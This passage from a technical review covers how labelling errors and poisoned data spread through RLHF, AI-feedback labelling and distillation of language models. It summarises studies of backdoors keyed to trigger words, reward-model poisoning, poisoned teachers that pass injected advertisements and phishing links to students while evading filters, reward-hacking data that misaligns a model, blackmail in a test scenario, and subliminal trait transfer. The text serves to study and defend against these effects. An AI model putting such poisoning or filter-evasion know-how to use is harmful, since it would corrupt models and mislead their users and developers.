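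The model learns from the honest examples which feature matters. The request for a bird and the name Michael always occur together in the original 600 examples, so those examples don't determine which of the two explains the old-fashioned answers. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression that prefers small weights. Suppose the request has weight a, the name has weight b, and the request's signal is three times as strong as the name's. The original examples require 3a + b = 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The name alone then has little effect on an unrelated question. The honest examples also require 3a = 0, which leaves b = 1.

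The same happened with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. When these examples made up the whole dataset, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that instruction were misaligned, about the same as before training. When they made up 20% of a dataset of the same size and the rest were honest answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate was 15.7%. The rate did not rise when the model was tested under the ordinary instruction.

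Too much dilution weakens the effect of corrupted data. In a version of the bird experiment with Gemma-3-4B, cutting the old-fashioned examples from 600 to 100 in a dataset of the same size reduced the rate from 77.3% to 7.7%. The added data also has to resemble the corrupted data. Unrelated instructions alone did not produce the effect, and adding them to a mixture that did weakened the backdoor.

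Preference datasets may provide this kind of contrast unintentionally. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the data also contained honest labels on similar harmful requests without the code word. Those labels may have helped the reward model connect the reversed preference to the code word alone, which would also explain why its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not suffer. Clarke and colleagues did not test reward models or DPO, so it is unclear how far their result applies to them. Still, their result makes the 5% threshold hard to apply to other datasets. The roughly 2,130 corrupted pairs behind that figure would be only 1.3% of the full HH-RLHF training set, and the additional honest pairs would not necessarily make them harmless.

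## AI feedback in place of human labels

Developers can avoid relying on tired, careless or dishonest annotators by having an AI judge label the preference pairs, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge doesn't get tired, but if it misreads one kind of response, it may mislabel every pair that includes that kind.

### From written principles to labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an Anthropic chatbot to be harmless without human labels for harm. They started with a chatbot trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. It answered each request, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. After four rounds of criticism and rewriting, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

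The resulting model wrote two responses to each request. Another language model compared them using the conversation and one of 16 principles, chosen at random. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". The probabilities that this second model gave to the two responses became the label. This process produced 182,831 labels from 16 principles. Bai and colleagues added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the combined data and used it for reinforcement learning.

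When the judge reasoned in writing before answering, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked best and kept the judge's overconfidence from reaching the policy. This limit caps the reward margin that a label can support at log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, the same cap that randomly flipping 40% of the labels would impose.

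In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a language model judge rating instructions and sometimes a few human-labelled examples. They ran the judge on every pair of responses twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the results. The smallest judge they tested, a version of Google's PaLM 2, chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest. Averaging cancels this position bias, but the averaged labels for the affected pairs carry little information about which response is better.

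Human error can still enter through the principles, which Bai and colleagues say they chose in an ad hoc way. A badly worded principle among the 16 would affect about 11,400 labels, compared with one for an annotator's mistake. The examples shown to a judge can similarly affect many labels. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, adding eight examples to detailed instructions lowered the judge's agreement with human labels from 77.4% to 69.8%. On harmlessness, adding two examples to basic instructions raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1%.

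Errors can also come from the judge's own training. The judge learned what "polite" or "ethical" means from human writing, and Anthropic had used human helpfulness labels to train the judge that reasoned in writing. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic also trained the reward model directly on such labels, including any errors they contained.

AI feedback is now used for more than preference labels. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes its use for evaluating models and for scoring responses against rubrics in subjects without an answer key. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) note in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it is also common to keep only the pairs on which enough judges agree. Such agreement is stronger evidence that a label is correct when the judges make different mistakes.

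### Why more labels may not help

Suppose a judge mislabels 20% of all pairs. Each label's error is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its variance σ² is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Now take n pairs of the same kind, such as pairs in which the user states a false belief. If any two errors in this group have correlation ρ, the variance of the group's error rate is

(σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

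The last term shrinks toward zero as n grows, but ρσ² remains. The n labels carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. The table compares independent errors with errors that have a correlation of 0.2.

| Labels in the group | Standard deviation of the error rate, independent errors | Standard deviation, correlation 0.2 | Equivalent independent labels at correlation 0.2 |
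|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 40 points | 1 |
| 10 | 12.6 points | 21.2 points | 3.6 |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 18.2 points | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 17.9 points | 5.0 |

With independent errors, a group of 100 labels almost always has an error rate near 20%, so a reward model can learn the right order from the majority. With correlated errors, the rate varies widely between groups, no matter how many labels each contains. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, the judge mislabels most of the pairs in about 8% of large groups, and a reward model that fits those labels will learn the wrong order for those groups.

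Human annotators' errors can also be correlated, as the earlier example of shared working conditions showed, but a thousand annotators have more varied habits than a single AI judge.

### Panels of judges

Combining several AI judges helps less when they make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority verdict of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The nine models' majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

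Hossain and colleagues measured the same effect on preference pairs, and *SynthAVE* (2026) measured it in product labelling for online shops. The table applies the formula above to judges instead of labels.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
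| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, various models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges. The panel tested was equivalent to 2.2, and the human annotators on the same items to 5.8. Some of these items have no clear answer, so the models may sometimes have shared a defensible reading rather than a mistake.

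The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study come from different companies and were 91–93% accurate on RewardBench. However, they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mislabelled test pairs could explain part of this, since accurate judges would all appear to fail on them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the three judges averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was 68% accurate.

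Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised its equivalent size on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. The larger panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, below the 93.3% of the three leading models alone. Making a panel's errors more independent therefore doesn't guarantee better labels if the added judges make many more errors.

### AI labels compared with human labels

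Lee and colleagues trained one policy on human labels (RLHF) and another on AI labels (RLAIF), then asked people to compare their outputs. People preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time, neither significantly different from a tie. They rated 88% of its responses to potentially harmful conversations as harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF policy and 64% for the model before either kind of training.

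The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human preferences on new pairs less accurately than those trained on human labels. Their accuracy was 74.2% compared with 79.3% on summaries, and 67.8% compared with 76.0% on helpfulness. Since the policies did equally well, some of the extra accuracy may have come from predicting annotators' habits rather than quality.

Lee and colleagues also removed the reward model and had the judge score each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those of a policy whose reward model was trained on the same judge's labels, or 56% after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model lost some of the judge's information and became outdated as the policy changed. The experiment also replaced comparisons with scores, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing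 the reward model.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, later used DPO to train copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, each on different labels for the same pairs. Another AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each trained policy with the model before DPO. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it preferred the trained policy on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts.

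| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| Original human labels | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| Human labels, with disputed ones reversed | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% of human labels placed at random | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% of human labels placed where errors seemed likely | 58.1 | 62.3 |

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed the labels that conflicted with its scores, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. The reversal raised the win rate by 4.7 points on HH-RLHF and by 0.8 points on TL;DR, though the second gain is too small to distinguish from chance with about 4,000 test prompts. The reward model had evidently averaged out many of the annotators' random mistakes. However, an AI scored the result, so the reversal may also have moved the labels toward preferences that AI judges share.

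The last row shows Xu and colleagues' method. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, obtained human labels for pairs where it was unsure or disagreed with those labels, and repeated the process. No new annotators took part. The "human" labels in the last two rows came from the dataset with disputed labels reversed. A reward model had already made those labels more consistent, which may have made the method look better than it is.

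The same study shows that a reward model can do little to correct a judge's consistent errors. With GPT-4o mini's labels on HH-RLHF, five rounds without human labels raised the reward model's accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With targeted human labels, it reached 87.7%.

### Biases in recent judges

A judge's errors do the most harm when they favour a feature that the policy can easily produce, because optimisation can then strengthen that feature, as it does with sycophancy. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested seven language-model judges by changing details that should not affect the verdict. The five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdict when the order of the two responses was swapped.

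Lukassen and colleagues note that earlier AI judges favoured longer responses even more than people do, and length can still mislead recent ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that wordiness biased judges able to read images more than the order of the responses did, and some judges strongly favoured a longer version of a response with the same meaning.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language-model judges. All eight changed verdicts when the order of the responses was swapped. Rewriting the better response in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The models' probabilities were well calibrated on ordinary pairs, but this did not prevent these biases. Developers who switch to these models to save money could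 reintroduce errors that the best judges have mostly stopped making.

Judge models may also favour their own responses. A strong model's responses often deserve to win, so a high rate of choosing them is weak evidence of bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used only pairs of responses that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale, to separate bias from quality. Among the 20 models tested, more capable ones often showed no less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. Asking judges to compare specific qualities separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The method assumes that the two scoring models can recognise equal quality, and any preferences they share would be counted as quality.

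### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a different model that learned from its text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 write responses to 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set and had the three original models judge these students against one another. For each student in a pair, they calculated

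(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

The preference leakage score is the average of this quantity over the two students. If the students are equally good, a score of 24% means that each teacher prefers its own student 62% of the time.

The score was 23.6% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini but −0.1% for those of GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage does not occur between every pair of models. The GPT-4o and Gemini score fell to 8.9% when the judges were different models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were from another series in the same family. The teachers could not reliably recognise their students' responses, but a small classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time. In a repeat with a newer Gemini judge, removing stylistic features from the responses lowered the score for GPT and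 Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

When the teachers labelled pairs for DPO instead of writing the training responses, the score was 5.2%. Labels therefore seem to pass on less of a judge's preferences than responses written by the judge do, though the DPO students had first trained on human-written responses. Even a small effect matters if the same judge later evaluates the policy, because its influence on the policy will appear as an improvement.

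### Judges under pressure

Wu tested whether AI judges would notice when their choice was swapped for the one they had rejected, a kind of swap that most of his human participants had missed. Fifteen models chose between responses in 200 pairs from HH-RLHF and gave reasons. Wu then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

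The models had an advantage over the people because their original choice and reasoning were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models state a choice without giving reasons, four of them accepted the false claim much more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

In another test, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models with valid results, the median rate of switching to the other response was 91.4%. A coding error invalidated the results for the other two models.

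In ordinary labelling, a judge is asked once and no one argues with its answer, so the 91.4% figure doesn't estimate how many AI labels are wrong. But it does suggest that opinions in the text a judge reads could change its verdict. For example, several of Lukassen and colleagues' typed decision models sided with a response after reading that most people preferred it. A policy trained against such a judge might learn to put similar claims in its responses, much as policies have learned to use words that trigger a faulty checker.

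### Whether written rules remove annotators' bias

The best evidence for written rules concerns evasive answers. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers often rewarded responses such as "I can't answer that", and the policy trained on their labels became evasive. The Constitutional AI policy was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. Rules are also easier to inspect and change than thousands of labels. When the policy's replies became too harsh, Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage this, and its behaviour seemed to improve.

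However, that comparison changed the instructions as well as the labeller. Anthropic had originally asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless response. It later told those evaluating the policies to prefer thoughtful answers over evasive ones, which appears to have lowered the evasive policy's scores. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from stating the rule clearly, which would also help human annotators. A fair test would give people and an AI judge the same written principles and train a policy on each set of labels.

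AI feedback can also introduce new patterns of behaviour. After too much training, the Constitutional AI policy told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its responses to provocative requests. The reward model was also trained on human labels for helpfulness, so the AI labels may not have been the only cause.

An AI judge can reduce or increase bias, depending on the biases of the annotators it replaces. Suppose half the annotators prefer, by 62 to 38, responses that endorse a user's false belief, and the other half prefer corrections by the same ratio, so that their combined labels favour neither. If they are all replaced by a judge that prefers endorsement by 62 to 38, a policy that initially endorses such beliefs 20% of the time will do so 64% of the time at an optimisation pressure of 4. If instead every annotator had preferred endorsement, and a written principle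 led the judge to prefer correction by 62 to 38, the rate would fall to 3%. Written rules are therefore most useful against a bias that annotators share and developers already know about, provided that the judge applies them reliably.

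## Distillation from teacher to student

Distillation puts a whole finished model, the teacher, between the human labels and the student that learns from its answers.

### Text and token probabilities

In text distillation, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student imitates the answers, with the same loss as for human demonstrations. Distillation on token probabilities, also called logit distillation, uses the probability T that the teacher gave to every possible next token v, based on the prompt x and the tokens so far. If S is the student's probability for the same token, the loss is:

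−Σₜ Σᵥ T(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · log S(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

To save memory, developers often keep only the teacher's most probable tokens at each position.

A labelling error can reach the student by either route. In the earlier example, annotators' slight preference for agreement led RLHF to produce a policy that endorses users' false beliefs 64% of the time. If another company trains a student on answers sampled from this policy, 64% of the relevant training examples will endorse a false belief, and a student that fits them will do the same. The dataset contains only fluent answers, with no preference labels to check or rejected responses to compare.

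The way the teacher's words are selected also matters. Suppose the teacher always gives its most probable answer. If it has a 64% chance of endorsing the belief on every such prompt, all the examples will endorse it, and if the chance is 36%, none will. Distillation on this text can therefore remove an error that the teacher would make in a minority of cases and magnify one that it would make in a majority. Training the student on the teacher's token probabilities instead preserves the original rates.

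### Soft labels and label noise

The best evidence for dampening comes from self-distillation, in which the student has the same design as its teacher and trains on the same examples. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, analyse a student that minimises

ξ · (loss on the teacher's predictions) + (1 − ξ) · (loss on the given labels)

The teacher's predictions are called soft labels because they are probabilities instead of definite answers. When ξ is 0, the student is a copy of the teacher, and when ξ is 1, it is trained without the original labels.

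For linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the effect can be calculated exactly. Along each direction in which the inputs vary, the teacher keeps a share k of the pattern it finds in the labels. This share is close to 1 where the inputs vary a lot and close to 0 where they vary little. A student with ξ = 1 shrinks the pattern by the same factor again, so it keeps k². If k is 0.9, the student keeps 81% of the pattern, and if k is 0.1, it keeps 1%. Random noise does most of its damage along directions where the inputs vary little, so the student removes much more of the noise than of the true pattern. A systematic error along a direction where the inputs vary a lot is mostly kept, so the student inherits it rather than filtering it out.

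A heavier penalty on the teacher's weights would also remove noise. Das and Sanghavi prove that well-tuned self-distillation can beat a well-tuned penalty, for instance when the true pattern lies mainly along the strong directions and the labels are noisy enough. In other cases it brings no improvement.

A simplified calculation shows how a student can correct labels that its teacher reproduced. Suppose that 40% of the cat pictures in a dataset are labelled "dog". A model that treated all cats alike would give each picture a 60% probability of being a cat. Real models also partly memorise individual labels, so suppose this one keeps 30% of the difference between each label and that average. The teacher gives a mislabelled cat a probability of 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 42% and still classifies it as a dog. The student trains on the teacher's probabilities and keeps 30% of the remaining difference,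 which gives 0.6 − 0.09 × 0.6 = 55%, so it classifies the picture correctly. If more than half the cats were mislabelled, the average would fall below 50% and distillation could not correct the labels.

Das and Sanghavi prove a similar result for binary classification with randomly flipped labels. With one setting of the penalty, the student is always right when between 37.5% and 46.1% of labels are flipped, while the teacher repeats every flipped label. The teacher may be right without distillation when fewer labels are flipped, and the student also fails when many more are flipped.

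They also tested self-distillation on image classifiers, training only the last layer of a network. The table shows the student's gain in accuracy over the teacher, in percentage points, when the student learned only from soft labels. "Confusable" errors replaced the correct label with one of a few similar or easily confused classes, such as "shark" for a picture of a ray.

| Labels corrupted | Caltech-256, random | Caltech-256, confusable | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, confusable | Food-101, random | Food-101, confusable |
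|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 2.32 | 0.63 | 1.19 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 5.08 | 1.34 | 2.80 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 8.54 | 5.77 | 2.11 | 4.19 | 1.12 | 1.85 |

The student showed no gain when the labels were clean, but its gain grew as the labels got worse. It tolerated errors between easily confused classes as well as random ones, probably because the correct label was still the most common one for each class. Even at 50% corruption, the wrong labels were spread over at least four classes. A preference label has only two possible values, so an error that affects more than half the pairs of one kind makes the wrong label the most common one for that kind.

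With half the labels corrupted, the student usually did best with ξ above 1, which gives the original labels a negative weight. This moves the student away from labels that its teacher has already used. On Caltech-256 with random errors, raising ξ from 1 to 1.5 increased the gain from 8.5 to 10.0 points.

### Filtering the teacher's answers

Developers can also discard bad answers before training the student on them. Suppose 10% of a teacher's answers are wrong, and a filter removes 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Wrong answers then make up 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855) = 2.3% of what remains. The trust network described earlier filtered answers this way on questions with known answers.

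Filtering is less reliable for habits of behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three traits of a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They traced the confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher that wrote the training responses, while negative emotion depended less on the choice of teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with another teacher's removed both the confusion and the blackmail, but dropping the prompts from the dataset did not. Possibly the original teacher's remaining responses still carried the traits, while the new teacher's responses taught the student to behave differently. Engels and Nanda do not know which examples were responsible.

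Filters that look for harmful content can miss data whose harm lies in its effect on the model. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes datasets built around seven false facts. Each came in two versions, and only one version made a model misaligned. Two classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and a GPT-4o judge, flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any of these datasets and could not distinguish the versions. The same classifiers flagged 75.8% and 95.5% of examples of bad medical advice. Work at Anthropic by Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), likewise found that training data can pass screening and still misalign a model.

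### Poisoned teachers

The best evidence for magnification comes from an attack on the teacher's training data. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a teacher, Gemma2-9B, on 10,000 demonstrations from 20 tasks. They added a few poisoned demonstrations that performed their task properly but also advertised "Gibble", a fictitious company. The teacher answered 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks, and they trained the student, the smaller Gemma2-2B, on those answers.

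In the targeted version of the attack, 25 poisoned examples (0.25% of the data) all came from one task, summarising product reviews. The teacher then advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither did so on other tasks. In the untargeted version, 50 examples covered many of the student's tasks, and the advertisements also appeared in tasks that neither model had trained on. The table gives the percentage of biased responses from teacher and student. The last row is for a phishing link instead of an advertisement.

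| Teacher and student | Targeted task | Untargeted, student's training tasks | Untargeted, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, Gemma2-2B | 69.4 → 76.9 | 69.2 → 73.6 | 5.6 → 33.4 |
| Qwen2-14B, Qwen2-7B | 93.2 → 95.6 | 63.2 → 74.2 | 1.6 → 38.0 |
| Qwen2-14B, Gemma2-2B | 93.2 → 97.2 | 63.2 → 69.4 | 1.6 → 46.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B | 55.6 → 74.6 | 70.8 → 79.4 | 4.4 → 44.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, Qwen2-7B (link) | 82.8 → 92.2 | 63.6 → 69.0 | 5.6 → 32.0 |

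On unseen tasks, the students gave biased responses about 6 to 29 times as often as their teachers. The highest ratios are largely because the teachers' rates were so low (1.6% of 500 test responses is only eight), but an increase of 26 to 45 percentage points is still large. The rise from 69.4% to 76.9% is less certain, because over three runs the two rates varied by 9.8 and 7.2 points, about as much as the 7.5-point difference between them. The student's rate was higher in every row, which is better evidence than any one comparison.

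Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the spread to the variety of tasks among the poisoned examples. This variety leads the teacher to advertise on most of the student's training prompts, and the student learns to advertise elsewhere too. The numbers support this explanation. Only 50 of the teacher's 10,000 training examples contained advertisements, but at a rate of 69.2% the teacher would have put advertisements in about 3,460 of the student's 5,000. In the targeted attack, nine of the student's ten tasks contained no advertisements, so the student learned where not to use them.

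They also found that "Gibble" was often among the poisoned teacher's 64 most probable next tokens, but never among the clean teacher's. This could help explain what happens when students learn from token probabilities, but the students in the table learned only from text. Switching to token probabilities raised the bias by 4.2 points on the targeted task but lowered it from 36.6% to 32.8% on unseen tasks, so neither method was clearly safer.

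The figure of 0.25% makes the attack look more efficient than it was. The poisoned examples came from the student's tasks, which did not overlap with the teacher's ordinary tasks, so the teacher probably saw no honest example of the task under attack, as with prompts that contain an attacker's code word. The labels on the poisoned examples were all corrupt, so a rate of 69.4% is a reduction. Chaudhari and colleagues also did not train a small model directly on the poisoned dataset, so the higher rates could come partly from the students' size or starting point rather than from distillation. On unseen tasks, 50.6% of responses were biased when the student started from a pretrained model without instruction tuning, compared with 36.6% when it started from an instruction-tuned model.

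None of the filters they tried would have removed the poisoned examples from the teacher's data:

| Filter | Poisoned responses | Honest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how surprising a language model finds the text) | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0% toxic | 0% toxic |
| Regard, a test for negative descriptions of people | 32.9% negative | 61.4% negative |
| HONEST, a test for hurtful wording | 0.008 | 0.006 |
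| Qwen2-32B scoring bias from 1 to 10 | Low scores | About the same |

A perplexity filter would have discarded honest responses first, partly because of how the attack wrote its examples. One language model inserted the advertisement, another scored how biased the result looked, and the first revised it until the score was low. The scoring model belonged to the same Qwen2 family as the judge in the last row, which may have made that judge easier to fool. General knowledge tests did not reveal the attack either.

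### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Even a perfect filter for advertisements or false claims could let some of the teacher's traits pass to the student. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The student came to prefer the same animal. They called this subliminal learning and published an extended account in *Nature* in 2026.

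A shared starting model helps to explain it. Suppose both models start from weights θ₀ and that the teacher's trait corresponds to a small change Δ in those weights. On the number prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J measures how the outputs respond to each weight. One small training step with squared loss and step size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

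Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative, whatever the prompts are about. Learning to write the teacher's numbers moves the student toward the teacher's weights, and may bring the trait along. If the student starts from other weights, it responds differently to the same numbers and the guarantee disappears.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that a student trained on number sequences from that model shifted in nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Traits that they could not induce by adding such a direction did not transfer. Directions from one model also gave little or no help in predicting text from another,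 and OLMo's made Qwen's number sequences harder to predict.

The effect is fragile in some settings. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights. When a Qwen student learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves with a medium-sized adapter, compared with 9.1% with a small one and 10.3% with a very large one. Removing the standard system prompt that had been present in training reduced the medium-sized adapter's rate to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

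Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, nevertheless observed subliminal learning in a small model, Pythia-160M, with all weights trained. They also found that the teacher and student do not strictly need to share a starting model. They compared students of biased teachers with control students of unbiased ones across many training settings. The table shows how often a biased teacher's student exceeded every control, and how much the probability of naming the animal typically rose in those cases.

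| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

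Transfer through numbers was much weaker between different models, though it occurred more often than chance would explain. The strongest cases in Pythia often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

Part of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies, the resulting sequences preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. A filter that examines one sequence at a time could not detect such a pattern.

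Distillation on token probabilities depended less on a shared starting model. The student wrote ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 of them the teacher was more effective than one built from the student's own base model. The text did not mention bears, so someone reading it could not have seen the trait, but the trait was visible in the probabilities. The biased teacher placed bear-related tokens among its ten most probable more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer.

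Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, so they don't show that an annotator's habit, such as rewarding agreement, would spread in the same way. However, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits transfer in clusters, so a student might pick up traits besides the one its teacher was given. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to detect and prevent hidden transfer without knowing the trait in advance. Its tests used a single model, and its theory assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks, which would not be true of a backdoor.

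### Errors over several generations

Today's student can be tomorrow's teacher. As an illustration, suppose each student repeats a share t of its teacher's errors and adds new errors at a rate a. If e is the teacher's error rate, then

student's error rate = t · e + a

When t is below 1, the rate settles at a / (1 − t) over many generations, whatever the starting rate. With t = 0.7 and a = 2%, it settles at 6.7%. When t is above 1, the rate grows until it reaches its maximum.

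| Generation | t = 0.7, starting at 0% | t = 0.7, starting at 20% | t = 1.1, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 16.0% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 13.2% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 11.2% | 19.9% |
| 5 | 5.5% | 8.9% | 28.3% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 7.0% | 57.8% |

All three columns use a = 2%. With t at 0.7, starting with perfect labels would make almost no difference after ten generations, because by then most of the errors come from distillation itself. With t at 1.1, the error rate reaches 100% in the fifteenth generation.

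The poisoned-teacher experiments measured a single distillation step. Students of clean teachers never advertised Gibble, so *a* was zero, and the rise from 69.4% to 76.9% gives a *t* of 1.11. *t* can't stay at 1.11, since three more such steps would take the rate past 100%. For the teacher that started at 93.2%, *t* was only 1.03 or 1.04. The odds of a biased response grew more evenly, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 in all five targeted cases. The formula also fails on unseen tasks, because most of the student's bias on them came from the teacher's behaviour on other tasks, so *a* depended on how biased the teacher was on those other tasks.

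Studies of longer chains have mostly used classifiers with random label noise, and in these the errors shrink. *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) shows that each extra round of self-distillation raises the share of wrong labels that a classifier can overcome, as long as the correct label is the most common one in each class. The same happens in the cat example, where the teacher is right about every cat if fewer than 29% have the wrong label, its student if fewer than 45% do, and the student's student if fewer than 49% do. The errors vanish suddenly once this threshold rises above the share of wrong labels, instead of declining by a fixed share each round.

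*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that, in penalised linear regression, the expected error never rises from one round to the next if developers choose the best mixture of old labels and new predictions each time. The proof does not directly apply to chains that return to the original labels in every round, because the previous model may not be among the available mixtures. *CSRM-LLM* (2025) uses such a chain to train a language model that judges whether products match a search. Each round combines human labels with the previous model's soft labels to reduce the effect of annotators' mistakes.

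None of these studies follows a systematic labelling error through several generations of chatbots, so realistic values of t and a for that case are unknown. A value measured on one dataset may not hold for another. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, report that honest data can strengthen a backdoor, as it did in their bird-name experiment, even when the backdoor passes from teacher to student by subliminal learning. A student's developers could therefore raise t by adding honest data of their own.

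## Detecting and correcting corrupted labels

If developers know how often labels flip at random, they can cancel the average effect of the flips without identifying which labels are wrong. Systematic errors and deliberate corruption are harder to correct, because developers first have to know which labels to distrust.

### A loss that corrects for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the DPO loss so that its average over random flips equals the loss on correct labels. Suppose a pair's ordinary loss is a with the correct label and b with the label reversed. Let the corrected loss be a′ when the recorded label is correct and b′ when it is wrong. It has to satisfy two equations, since either response could be the better one:

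(1 − ε)a′ + εb′ = a

(1 − ε)b′ + εa′ = b

Solving them gives

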